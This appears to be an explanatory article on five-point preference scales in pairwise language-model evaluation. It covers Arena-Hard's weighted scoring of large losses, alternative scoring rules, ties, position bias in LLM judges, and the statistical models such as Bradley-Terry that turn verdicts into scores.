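# Five-point preference scales and the penalty for large losses in pairwise model evaluation

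## Comparing two answers and grading the difference

Pairwise evaluation compares two language models by giving them the same prompt and having a judge, either a person or another language model, pick the better response. Developers use it mainly for open-ended requests without an answer key, such as explaining a contract or planning a trip. In some evaluations, the judge also rates how much better the winning response is, and a large loss counts more than a small one.

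Suppose a user has a cake recipe for six people that takes 450 grams of flour, and asks how much to use for four. Model A answers 300 grams and shows the division. Model B answers 300 grams without showing it. A judge who only has to name the better answer will probably pick A because it shows the working. If model B had answered 350 grams instead, the judge would still pick A. Both comparisons are recorded as the same result, although model B's answer is correct in the first and would make the cake dry in the second.

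The five-point comparison scale records both which answer is better and by how much. Its verdicts are: A much better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, B much better. When model A gives a correct answer with working, model B takes a small loss for giving the correct answer without working and a large loss for giving a wrong answer. A judge who sees no value in the working can call the first case a tie, which a binary choice of winner does not allow.

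Margins also matter when judges disagree. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) describes two people comparing the same two items. One strongly prefers the first item, and the other slightly prefers the second. Their binary judgements cancel out, but their grades put the first item ahead. The paper uses this example to introduce, and then dispute, the natural conclusion that graded verdicts must rank things more accurately than binary choices do.

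### Candidate, baseline and win rate

Most evaluations of this type compare one model under test, the candidate, with one fixed opponent, the baseline. Using a fixed baseline reduces the number of pairings. Comparing twenty models with one another takes 190 pairings, while comparing each of them with a single baseline takes twenty. However, two candidates are never compared directly, so their order depends entirely on how each performs against the baseline.

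The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the candidate wins, with a tie counted as half a win. A candidate with 240 wins, 60 ties and 200 losses over 500 prompts has a win rate of (240 + 30) / 500, or 54 per cent. The margins of those wins and losses do not affect the win rate.

Judges can also favour an answer because of its position rather than its quality. The standard precaution is an order swap, in which the judge compares the same pair twice with the answers' positions exchanged. A food-tasting experiment in *Developing Multiple Paired Comparisons Model for Analysis of Variance Technique* (Jameel, 2025) also used both orders, but split them between tasters. Thirty tasters compared six kinds of potato chips in pairs, fifteen with each pair in one order and fifteen in the reverse order. A score of 3 meant a strong preference for the chip served first, and -3 a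 strong preference for the chip served second.

When chip A came first, the average score was -0.2, a faint preference for B. When B came first, the average was 1.2, a clear preference for B. Averaging over the two orders gives B a lead of 0.7 points and whichever chip came first an advantage of half a point. A different group of only fifteen people tasted each order, so chance may account for much of that half point. Across all the pairs, Jameel found no significant effect of serving order. A single language model can judge both orders, which removes the difference between groups of tasters.

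### Turning wins into strengths

A win rate describes results against one particular opponent. To place several competitors on a common scale, evaluators often use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a single number, a strength s_i, and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths:

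P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j)))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. If model i is stronger than model j by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73, so i should win roughly 73 comparisons in a hundred. A difference of 2 gives 88 in a hundred, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, writes the same relation in terms of odds, with the logarithm of the odds that i wins equal to the difference in strengths.

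In practice, the evaluator starts with a record of wins and losses and works back to the strengths that make this record most probable. Adding 5 to every strength would not change any prediction, because only the differences matter, so the evaluator can fix the baseline at zero. The candidate with the 54 per cent win rate then has a strength of about 0.16, the natural logarithm of 0.54 / 0.46.

Giving each competitor only one number is a strong simplification. If A is more likely than not to beat B, and B is more likely than not to beat C, then in the Bradley-Terry model A must also be more likely than not to beat C. People's stated preferences sometimes run in a circle instead. De Beuckelaer, Toonen and Davidov (2013), in *On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons*, report that in a consumer study across fourteen countries 27.8 per cent of respondents produced at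 least one such circle among five alternatives. This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the model concerns probabilities and so allows occasional circles. The respondents also had to divide eleven points between the two alternatives in each pair, which made a tie impossible, so somebody with no preference could produce a circle by accident.

For graded verdicts, the more important limit is that the two-outcome Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for the margin of a win or loss. A candidate that wins 54 per cent of its comparisons narrowly and loses the rest disastrously receives a strength of 0.16, the same as one that wins 54 per cent by a wide margin and loses the rest narrowly. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to use the grades, either by changing what counts as a win or by choosing a statistical model with more than two outcomes.

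### Why "much better" is not twice "slightly better"

Including the grades in a calculation requires turning words into numbers, and the words do not determine which numbers to use. Ordinal data have only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. First may have beaten second by a tenth of a second, and second may have beaten third by a minute. Interval data also have meaningful distances. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30.

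The verdicts on a five-point comparison scale are ordinal. "Much better" is further from a tie than "slightly better", but the scale doesn't define how much further. Scoring "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 2 preserves the order, but so does scoring them as 1 and 3, or 1 and 10. Each choice assumes a distance between the grades that the judge never expressed.

The choice of weights can reverse a result. Among the fifteen tasters in Jameel's experiment who had chip A before chip B, six preferred A, five preferred B and four had no preference. A won on a plain count. But three of B's five supporters had a strong preference, compared with one of A's six, so B won by three points when slight, moderate and strong preferences were worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The two results follow from different decisions about how many slight preferences one strong preference is worth, and neither is a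 mistake.

The distances between grades can be estimated from the data rather than fixed in advance. Agresti tried this with an experiment from the 1950s in which thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, grading each preference as mild, moderate or strong. He fixed a strong preference at 3 and estimated the other two. Even spacing would have put mild at 1 and moderate at 2, but the estimates were 1.93 and 2.32, so a strong preference was worth about one and a half mild ones instead of three. However, the model with estimated distances fitted the data no better than the simpler one with even spacing, so the experiment does not show that even spacing was wrong, only that a few hundred verdicts can leave the distances uncertain.

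The name evaluators give to such scales hides some of this difficulty. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) present Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of test prompts on which a language model grades pairs of answers. They call their grades a "5-point Likert scale" and cite the American psychologist Rensis Likert's work of 1932. Likert measured attitudes, such as people's views on race relations and international affairs. He gave each respondent a series of statements on one subject to mark on a range from strong approval to strong disapproval, then numbered the responses from 1 to 5 and added them up. His scale was the total over many statements, and he checked whether each statement agreed with the rest before relying on it.

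A single graded comparison uses the five ordered responses of a Likert scale but does not sum responses across statements. Survey researchers call such a question a Likert-type item. Chance errors in individual responses average out in a total over twenty statements, but not in a single verdict on one pair of answers. A benchmark combines verdicts over hundreds of prompts, which resembles Likert's procedure, but those prompts are different tasks, and the total describes the candidate's performance across them. It does not make the judge's "much better" on any one prompt more dependable or establish how far that grade lies from "slightly better".

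### Graded comparison before language models

Psychologists compared things in pairs long before anyone asked for the differences to be graded. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a method for measuring qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. His observers could answer only "better" or "worse", not "equal", so the method measured differences through repeated comparisons. An observer who compares the same two specimens many times will not always choose the same one, because the impression each one makes varies. Thurstone treated the impressions from each specimen as a bell curve and defined the distance between two specimens as the distance between the centres of their curves.

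As heavily overlapping curves move apart, the worse specimen goes from winning often to almost never winning, so we can calculate the distance between the curves from the proportion of wins if we know their spread. The simplest version of the law assumes that all specimens have the same spread and that their impressions vary independently. The distance is then 1.41 times the point on the standard bell curve that corresponds to the observed proportion. A win rate of 84 per cent corresponds to the point 1, so a specimen that wins that often lies 1.41 spreads above its rival. The Bradley-Terry model, which Xu and colleagues present alongside Thurstone's, has the same structure. Both apply a fixed curve to a difference in strength, but Thurstone's is normal and Bradley and Terry's is logistic.

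Both methods infer the size of a difference from how often one item beats the other, and Thurstone himself showed that this inference can fail. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, he constructed a case with three specimens whose impressions varied by different amounts. One neighbouring pair lay one and a half times as far apart as the other, yet the better specimen won 71 per cent of the comparisons in both pairs, because impressions varied more in the pair with the larger gap.

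The alternative is to ask judges how large the difference is. Henry Scheffé, another American statistician, published an analysis of such data in 1952, the same year as Bradley and Terry's model. The scale has seven grades. In Jameel's wording, a judge may have no preference or may prefer either object slightly, moderately or strongly. As Agresti explains, Scheffé gave the grades fixed numbers and analysed them by ordinary least squares, the standard technique for fitting averages to measurements. This method is convenient and remains common, but it treats ordinal verdicts as interval data, using distances between grades that the analyst chose.

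Market researchers took up the same idea and called it graded paired comparison. De Beuckelaer and colleagues define it as a task in which consumers rate both the direction and the intensity of a preference, for instance by dividing seven points between two brands. Agresti used the five-grade version in a cola tasting he ran in 1989, in which 53 University of Florida students compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi. He recorded the grades as >>, >, =, < and <<.

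Telephone engineers needed graded comparisons because many of their listening tests used degradation scales, on which the best grade means that the listener hears no damage. Such a scale cannot register an improvement, and some equipment, such as a noise filter, may make speech clearer than the original. In August 1996 the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, approved a revision of its Recommendation P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996). The main change was an annex on comparison category rating. In this procedure, as described by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, listeners hear two samples in random order and rate the second against the first on a scale from -3, "Much worse", to 3, "Much better". The testing company FORCE Technology recommends the method for systems that may improve or degrade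 speech in comparison with a reference. The reference corresponds to the baseline in model evaluation, and the random order serves the same purpose as an order swap.

In these older uses, a strong preference counted for more than a weak one in either direction, and the aim was to measure a difference accurately. When developers applied graded comparison to language models, they emphasized losses. In April 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind the public voting site Chatbot Arena, announced the first version of Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares each candidate with a fixed baseline and chooses among five labels. LMSYS wrote in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* that, with this method, a model "will be penalized more in big losses than small losses". It also reported that the penalty was effective in separating models.

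## How a five-point comparison scale is built

The five labels in Arena-Hard are the last step of a longer procedure. The designer of such a scale has to choose the number of grades, the wording of each one and whether to allow a tie. The designer also decides what the judge must do before giving a verdict and how a program will find that verdict in the judge's text. Each of these choices can change how many large losses a candidate receives for the same answers.

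### From prompt to verdict in Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts, which Li and colleagues selected from 200,000 user queries to Chatbot Arena. Most are well-defined technical problems. The candidate and the baseline each answer every prompt. In the original version, the baseline is GPT-4-0314, an early release of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the default judge is the later GPT-4-Turbo. The judge receives the prompt and both answers, with the answers labeled Assistant A and Assistant B.

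The judge must first answer the prompt itself. It then compares both answers with its own and corrects any mistakes it finds. Next it considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, where "helpful" means that an answer responds correctly to the prompt or follows its instructions. If the prompt is ambiguous, asking the user for clarification counts as more helpful than guessing. The judge considers creativity only when the task calls for it, and finally checks for missing information that the user would have wanted.

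The verdict comes after this explanation. A language model produces its text in order, so reasons that come first can influence the verdict, while reasons that come afterwards can only justify it. The judge ends with one of five codes, which mean different things for the candidate depending on its position:

| Code | Wording in the judge prompt | If the candidate is A | If the candidate is B |
|---|---|---|---|
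| A>>B | Assistant A is significantly better | large win | large loss |
| A>B | Assistant A is slightly better | small win | small loss |
| A=B | Tie, relatively the same | tie | tie |
| B>A | Assistant B is slightly better | small loss | small win |
| B>>A | Assistant B is significantly better | large loss | large win |

The judge puts the code in double square brackets, so a program can find it without having to interpret the explanation.

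In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a folk melody in ABC notation, a way of writing tunes with ordinary letters and numbers. The judge composed its own melody, then compared one by GPT-4 with one by GPT-3.5-Turbo. It found no significant mistakes in either and gave GPT-4 a small win for a more traditional structure. But the bars in both tunes are too short. Their headers specify four beats to a bar, while GPT-4's bars contain two and GPT-3.5-Turbo's contain three. The judge missed this error even though it had first written a melody that kept to its own stated rhythm.

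The program then judges every pair in both orders, so 500 prompts give 1,000 verdicts. If the judge slightly favours whichever answer comes first, an evenly matched candidate gets a small win in one order and a small loss in the other, and the two cancel out. Many models change their verdicts when the order changes. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and counted how often the second verdict failed to mirror the first. The rate was 25 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 per cent for a small Qwen model and 76 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Some of this is chance rather than a preference for a position, since a model may also change its verdict when it sees the same order twice.

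An order swap doubles the number of judgments. Assigning positions at random, as *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) did with human annotators, requires only one judgment per pair. Although random assignment keeps position bias from systematically favoring either model over many prompts, the bias can still affect any single verdict. Swapping the order of 500 pairs of answers produces 1,000 verdicts, but these contain less independent evidence than verdicts on 1,000 different prompts would.

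The procedure can use different judges. Version 2.0 of the benchmark, released in 2025, uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, according to the project's public code repository.

### Other ways to prepare the judge

Writing its own answer first helps a judge only if it can solve the problem. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses checklists instead. For each of its 1,024 tasks, taken from real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted five to ten questions about what a good answer should contain, and people reviewed them. The judge uses the same checklist for every candidate's answer to a task, so its standard is more constant than if it wrote a new answer each time. A checklist can omit the point on which an answer fails, but *WildBench* instructs the judge not to limit its assessment to the listed questions.

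The WildBench judge analyses each answer separately. It then fills in separate fields for where the answers are equally good, where A is better and where B is better, so it has to look for strengths even in the answer it goes on to reject. The verdict goes in a last field called "choice", which a program reads.

OpenAI had asked even more of human judges for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. *WebGPT* (2021) describes how contractors read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well they supported each claim. They then compared the answers on several qualities before giving an overall rating. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. For most of the project, OpenAI required the full procedure in only a tenth of comparisons and just the overall rating in the rest.

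OpenAI thought that researching whether a claim was true was too difficult and subjective, so it asked contractors to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported the claim. Even with careful instructions, two contractors agreed on which answer was better only 73 per cent of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. This figure does not include disagreement about how much better the answer was.

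### Four, five or seven steps

The simplest graded scale has four steps, with "better" and "slightly better" in each direction. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for testing methods that learn from human feedback, used such a scale. Some of its pairs differed only in punctuation, but annotators still had to prefer one answer. "Slightly better" was defined as a very marginal advantage, and annotators were asked to use it as rarely as possible. About 18 per cent of the verdicts were slight preferences.

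A four-step scale has no midpoint, so the judge must favor one response in every comparison. This is convenient for a developer who wants to train a model on the results, but a judge who sees no difference has to make up a preference. If these choices are random, they cancel out over many prompts but make the result noisier. They don't cancel out if the judge follows an irrelevant habit, such as picking the longer answer.

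A fifth step, the tie, removes this pressure, but it also lets the judge avoid difficult comparisons. Lin and colleagues anticipated this and told their judge to use the tie "sparingly". The Arena-Hard prompt has no such instruction, and its one example of a finished verdict is a tie. Whether that example encourages ties is an open question.

A seven-point scale, such as the one telephone engineers use to compare speech samples, adds a plain "better" between "slightly better" and "much better". This helps when an answer solves the user's problem but leaves out an important warning, which is worse than clumsy wording but not as bad as a wrong solution. On a five-point scale, the judge has to treat the omission as either a slight or a large difference.

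A seven-point scale is more precise than a five-point scale but produces more borderline cases. It has six boundaries between neighbouring grades instead of four, and a judge who is unsure where a boundary lies can choose the grade on either side. Each grade also receives fewer verdicts on average. For 1,000 verdicts, the average is 200 per grade on a five-point scale and about 143 on a seven-point scale. The designer must also decide how much the additional grade counts.

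Meta used a finer scale to collect human preference data for its Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers, and then rated their preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Four strengths in each direction give eight possible verdicts, with no tie. Splitting the task in two helps because annotators settle which answer is better before considering by how much.

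The weakest grade carries very little information about which answer is better. A model that Meta trained to predict which answer people found more helpful was right 81 per cent of the time when the preference was significant, but only 55 per cent of the time when it was negligible or unsure. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The annotators also agreed with one another more often when the answers were clearly different. The share of weak preferences grew as Meta's models improved. As models become more alike in quality, more verdicts fall near the middle of the scale, so the design of the middle grades matters more.

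Developers have often discarded some of the detail they collected. The AlpacaFarm team binarised its verdicts before training, and OpenAI merged WebGPT's "much better" and "better". For Llama 3, Meta kept four strengths but renamed the lowest "marginally better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta then trained only on pairs in the top two grades. All three cases concern training data, for which it may be enough to know which response is better. The finer grades could still be useful in an evaluation, where a developer may want to know the size of a loss.

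### How the wording moves the boundary

Two scales with the same number of steps can still divide verdicts differently:

| Source | Possible verdicts | Grades of preference, strongest first | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5 | significantly better; slightly better | "Tie, relatively the same" |
| Lin and colleagues | 5 | much better; only slightly better | same quality, for sparing use |
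| *WebGPT* | 5 | much better; better | "Equally good" |
| *AlpacaFarm* | 4 | better; slightly better | none |
| *Llama 2* | 8 | significantly better; better; slightly better; negligibly better / unsure | none |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 8 | significantly better; better; slightly better; marginally better | none |

The scales differ most in their inner grade. In Arena-Hard and WildBench it is a slight preference, so an answer with a clear but moderate advantage fits neither the inner nor the top grade well. In WebGPT it is "better", which covers modest to substantial advantages and leaves "much better" for exceptional cases. AlpacaFarm instead uses the inner grade only for marginal differences and the top grade for every larger advantage.

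A judge who finds one answer moderately better than another would probably label it "better" in both WebGPT and AlpacaFarm, but "better" is the weaker grade in WebGPT and the stronger one in AlpacaFarm. If an evaluator treated the outer grades as large wins and losses, the same opinion would count as a small loss for the worse answer in WebGPT and a large loss in AlpacaFarm. The share of large losses is therefore comparable across benchmarks only if their labels mean the same thing.

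None of the five-point scales in the table defines its grades by an example or a consequence, so the judge has to work out from the words alone where a slight difference ends. Strict and lenient judges can therefore grade the same difference differently, and the wording gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

### What a tie means

Judges can choose the middle option for different reasons. The two answers may be equally good or equally bad, or the judge may be undecided because the comparison is too difficult or because each answer is better in a different respect. WebGPT's label, "Equally good", literally describes only the first case, but contractors had no other label for two equally bad answers. Llama 2's lowest grade covers both a tiny preference and uncertainty, so nobody can tell afterwards which one the annotator meant.

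Many human preference datasets have no middle option. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) attributes this to the impression that indifference gives no useful information about the two answers. The study allowed a middle option for language models acting as annotators, because their preferences are often unclear and a forced choice would have hidden that uncertainty.

Ties can also come from the way an evaluator combines verdicts. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* let annotators choose "both good" or "both bad" and counted either choice as a tie. It also recorded a tie when equal numbers of annotators favoured each model, so a five-to-five split had the same result as ten votes of "both bad". WildBench creates ties to correct for judges' tendency to favour long answers. It changes a small win to a tie if the winning answer is longer than the other by more than a set number of characters,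 but leaves large wins unchanged.

That rule made little difference to how well the benchmark's results matched people's votes. Across 14 models, the correlation between WildBench scores and Chatbot Arena ratings was 0.973 without the rule and 0.976 with a limit of 500 characters. But the rule makes the line between a small and a large win more important, because that line now also determines whether length matters.

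A draw is usually taken to mean that the two models are about equally capable. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots for web search and images. The sets contain about 160,000 comparisons in total, and draws make up between 30 and 40 per cent of each. Each vote recorded either a winner or a draw, with no grade for how strongly the voter preferred the winner.

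Public arenas usually adjust ratings after each vote, as in chess. In the Elo system, a model rated 1,100 should score about 0.64 against one rated 1,000, counting a draw as half a win. If they draw, the higher-rated model has scored less than expected and loses points to the lower-rated one, about 2.8 with a typical step size of 20. This makes sense if the draw is evidence that the models are closer in ability than their ratings suggest, but not if the question was so easy that any model would have answered it.

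Tang and colleagues went through the votes in chronological order and predicted each result from the current ratings. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws. This made the predictions more accurate, even though they still had to cover draws. The average gain was 3.0 per cent for Elo, 1.1 per cent for a Bradley-Terry system and 0.5 to 0.7 per cent for two systems that also track how uncertain each rating is. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not improve accuracy, so the gain did not come merely from using less data.

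These gains are relative, and the absolute gains are small. On the search votes, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9 to 45.0 per cent. The result shows that draws added more noise than information to these ratings, but not much noise.

To find out where the draws came from, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were more likely for the easiest queries (risk ratio 1.37) and the most objective ones (1.35). If 35 per cent of comparisons normally end in a draw, a risk ratio of 1.37 means that about 48 per cent of comparisons on the easiest queries do. Draws were hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings, and became slightly rarer only among the most unequal tenth of pairings.

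The pattern is plausible, because two models can both name the capital of Australia correctly even if they differ greatly in ability. But the evidence comes from one model's ratings of the queries, and only the lowest category on each scale had clearly more draws than usual. The pattern also matters less for a benchmark such as Arena-Hard than for a public arena, where a model may happen to get many easy queries. Every candidate in a benchmark gets the same prompts, so a prompt on which everyone ties with the baseline brings the scores closer together without changing their order. Choosing difficult prompts, as Li and colleagues did, reduces the number of such ties.

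Ties can also be made more informative by giving the judge more than one kind. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) does this for AI agents that operate a computer. Two agents carry out the same task at the same time on identical virtual desktops, and a human judge compares the results without knowing which agent is which. The judge can choose either side, declare a tie, reject both results as unacceptable, or abstain.

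CoArena stores "both unacceptable" as a separate label because it describes quality, but treats it as a tie in the ratings because it expresses no preference. Suppose two agents both fail 60 out of 100 tasks and each win 20 of the rest. They receive the same ratings as two agents that tie on those 60 because both succeed, and only the stored labels show the difference. An abstention doesn't affect the ratings, and the comparison returns to the queue for another judge. Undecided judges therefore don't add ties, but disagreement between judges still can. If one judge prefers the first agent, another prefers the second, and a third finds both unacceptable, the result is a tie.

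A five-point comparison scale could split its middle label in two so that evaluators could report separately how often both answers failed. The order of the five grades would stay the same.

### A polished answer with a fatal error

A graded scale is hardest to apply when one answer is better in most respects but wrong in the one that matters. Suppose a user wants a command that deletes log files more than thirty days old. Answer A has headings, an explanation of every option and advice on making a backup, but its command contains "-30" instead of "+30", so it would delete the last thirty days of logs and keep the old ones. Answer B is a single line with the correct command.

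A judge first has to notice the error. Feng and colleagues tested their method against LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs designed to mislead, in which one answer is correct and the other only looks appealing. Across thirteen judge models, those that were more consistent when the answers swapped places tended to do better on these pairs, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

If the judge misses the error, answer A wins. In Arena-Hard, it might win by a large margin because of its detail. In WildBench, the length rule would turn a small win into a tie if A were long enough, but it would leave a large win unchanged, so it protects the plain answer only when the judge slightly prefers the polished one.

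If the judge notices the error, the Arena-Hard instructions favor B, since a helpful answer has to be correct, but they don't determine how large A's loss should be. A judge who takes "slightly better" to describe the difference between the texts gives A a small loss, because A is the superior answer except for one wrong character. A judge who takes it to describe the difference between the outcomes gives A a large loss, because A's user loses logs they needed while B's user gets a tidy disk. The wording allows both readings, and judges do vary as a result. LMSYS found that Claude 3 Opus often treated the errors it found as minor, while GPT-4-Turbo penalized errors heavily.

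The other label sets lead to different results. WildBench's "only slightly better" is a little narrower than Arena-Hard's wording, and a checklist question about which files the command deletes would draw attention to the failure. Under WebGPT's labels, a judge could call B "better" without minimising the error, and A would receive the milder of the two losses. In AlpacaFarm, B's advantage is more than marginal, so B would get the top grade, but so would an answer that was only somewhat clearer.

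A designer could remove much of this ambiguity by defining the grades by what each answer achieves for the user. "Much worse" might mean that an answer fails at the user's main task while the other succeeds, and "slightly worse" that both succeed but one is less clear or complete. Answer A would then receive a large loss, however good its explanation. Judges could still disagree about partial failures, such as a command that works on most computers but not all, but the disagreement would be about whether the answer works, which they can often check by running the command.

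## How verdicts become a score, and how much more a large loss costs

In Arena-Hard, the penalty for large losses comes from the scoring program, not from the five labels. The judge's instructions describe the verdicts without numbers, and a separate program later assigns each one a value. Accounts of the benchmark tend to merge these two steps. Li and colleagues present the five-point scale and write in the next sentence that "this scoring method penalizes models more heavily for large losses". LMSYS also described the penalty as a consequence of asking for five labels. However, an evaluator can collect the same labels and count a large loss the same as a small one.

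*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), a study of how evaluators should choose a baseline, has judges grade each pair from 2, a clear win for the candidate, to -2, a clear loss. Before calculating win rates, the study converts the grades to 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A clear loss and a slight loss therefore both count as 0, though the data still include the original grades.

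### Four rules for the same five verdicts

Suppose a candidate has *n* verdicts in total: *a* large wins, *b* small wins, *t* ties, *c* small losses and *d* large losses. Binarising them gives the ordinary win rate:

binarised win rate = (a + b + t/2) / n

Linear scoring uses the grades and spaces them equally. In WildBench, Lin and colleagues give a candidate 1 point when its answer is much better than the baseline's, 0.5 when it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, -0.5 when it is slightly worse and -1 when it is much worse. The score is the average:

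linear score = (a + b/2 - c/2 - d) / n

The result lies between -1 and 1, and the WildBench leaderboard multiplies it by 100. Adding 100 to the leaderboard figure and halving the sum converts it to the 0 to 100 scale of a win rate. For instance, GPT-4o's 35.7 becomes about 68.

The 35.7 is an average over three baselines of different strength (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B). Lin and colleagues used three because they thought a single baseline could give noisy and biased results. For example, Llama 3 70B leads Claude 3 Opus by 21.0 to 20.1 on their leaderboard, but Opus would have led by 34.3 to 31.9 if Claude 3 Haiku had been the only baseline.

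Some evaluators express equal spacing as shares of a win. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, a benchmark in which models propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence, such as the records of an accident whose cause is still unknown. The five verdicts are worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 wins, so a small loss counts as a quarter of a win. Each share is the WildBench reward plus 1, divided by 2, so the two scoring rules always rank candidates in the same order against a single baseline.

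HypoArena also compares the models with one another, so the ranking can depend on how the results are combined. Zhong and colleagues average the verdicts from the two answer orders and fit a Bradley-Terry model with an extra parameter for ties. Three neighbouring entries on their leaderboard are GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and a set of reference hypotheses drawn from experts' documents. Their win rates are 59.1, 58.2 and 57.8 per cent, but their ratings put them in the reverse order, at 1581.9, 1582.7 and 1590.5.

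Arena-Hard uses weights instead of equal spacing. A large win counts as three wins and a large loss as three losses. A small verdict counts once, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, a study of how often Arena-Hard verdicts change when the judge runs again, gives the same weights. They produce the weighted win rate:

W = (3a + b + t/2) / (3a + b + t + c + 3d)

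| Rule | Large win | Small win | Tie | Small loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, as in WildBench | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | -0.5 | -1 |
| Win shares, as in HypoArena | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weighted, as in Arena-Hard | 1, counted three times | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, counted three times |

Linear scoring gives a large loss a lower value than a small one. Arena-Hard's rule gives both losses the value 0 but counts the large one three times. The extra copies increase the denominator of the score without adding to the numerator, so how much a large loss lowers the score depends on the rest of the candidate's record.

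The weights also affect prompts on which the judge contradicts itself, for example by calling the candidate much better in one answer order and much worse in the other. Linear scoring treats this the same as two ties. Arena-Hard counts the two orders separately, as three wins and three losses. These also average to a tie, but they have the weight of six verdicts instead of two, so they pull a strong candidate's score towards 50 per cent about three times as much as two real ties would.

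### Why the Bradley-Terry fit gives the same number

Arena-Hard's program fits one Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts on all candidates, then converts each candidate's strength into a predicted win rate against the baseline. When candidates are compared only with the baseline, this win rate equals W, even though the program doesn't use the formula for W.

Call a candidate's weighted wins N and its total weight D, so that W = N/D. Let p be the candidate's chance of beating the baseline according to the model. The best strength is the one that makes the candidate's record most probable, which means that it maximises

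N log p + (D - N) log(1 - p)

The derivative of this expression with respect to the strength is N - Dp. It is positive when p is below N/D and negative when p is above it, so the maximum is at p = N/D, which is W. The expression doesn't involve any other candidate, so fitting fifty candidates together gives each the same score as fitting it alone.

The program enters every verdict twice and records a tie once as a win and once as a loss, so a tie is worth half a win. LMSYS reported that the Bradley-Terry scores were more statistically stable than the win rate against the baseline alone. The algebra doesn't support this difference, because the Bradley-Terry fit and the weighted win rate are the same number.

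Two things can make them differ. The first is regularisation, a common addition to such fits that pulls extreme strengths towards zero. It would move scores towards 50 per cent, but Arena-Hard's program switches it off. The second is an adjustment for writing style, which Li and colleagues added later and which changes the statistical model.

### When the rules disagree

Two hypothetical candidates, P and Q, show how much a score depends on the scoring rule. Each has 100 verdicts against the baseline. P has 60 small wins and 40 large losses, while Q has 40 large wins and 60 small losses.

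| Rule, on a scale from 0 to 100 | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 60 | 40 |
| Linear | 45 | 55 |
| Weighted, as in Arena-Hard | 33.3 | 66.7 |

P's linear score is (30 - 40) / 100, or -0.1, which becomes 45 on the 0-to-100 scale. Its weighted win rate is 60 / (60 + 120), because its 40 large losses count as 120. Q's record is the exact reverse of P's, so the two scores add up to 100 under every rule.

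P leads when only the winner matters. Q leads under both rules that use the grades, by 10 points with equal spacing and by 33 with Arena-Hard's weights. P and Q would tie if a large verdict were worth 1.5 small ones, since 40 × 1.5 = 60. In the typewriter ribbon experiment that Agresti analysed, a strong preference was worth about 1.55 mild ones, which would leave P and Q almost level.

Real models have more mixed records, but the choice of rule can still change whether a model scores above or below the baseline. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists the benchmark's results for 72 models on an equally spaced scale. Gemini 1.5 Flash averages 50.75 on that page, slightly ahead of the baseline, but scores 49.6 in Li and colleagues' weighted table, slightly behind it.

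If both figures come from the same 1,000 verdicts, Gemini must have had roughly 40 to 55 more large losses than large wins, and roughly 105 to 140 more small wins than small losses. This is a mild version of P's pattern. The published confidence interval for the weighted score runs from 47.4 to 52.4, so the data do not show whether Gemini is above or below the baseline. Yi-Large and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also change places. They score 57.6 and 58.0 respectively on the equally spaced scale, and 63.7 and 62.3 on the weighted one. These gaps are also smaller than the margins of error.

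The effect on the spread of scores is more visible. GPT-4-Turbo scores 68.5 on the equally spaced scale and 82.6 on LMSYS's weighted leaderboard, while Mistral Large scores 43.7 and 37.7. The gap between them grows from 25 points to 45.

Some of this spread does not come from large verdicts. A candidate with 70 small wins and 30 small losses scores 70 both under Arena-Hard's weights and when verdicts are binarised, but only 60 under linear scoring, because a small win is then worth 0.75. Linear scores lie closer to 50 whenever many verdicts are small. So a wider spread alone is not evidence that the weights distinguish models better.

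### What a large loss costs

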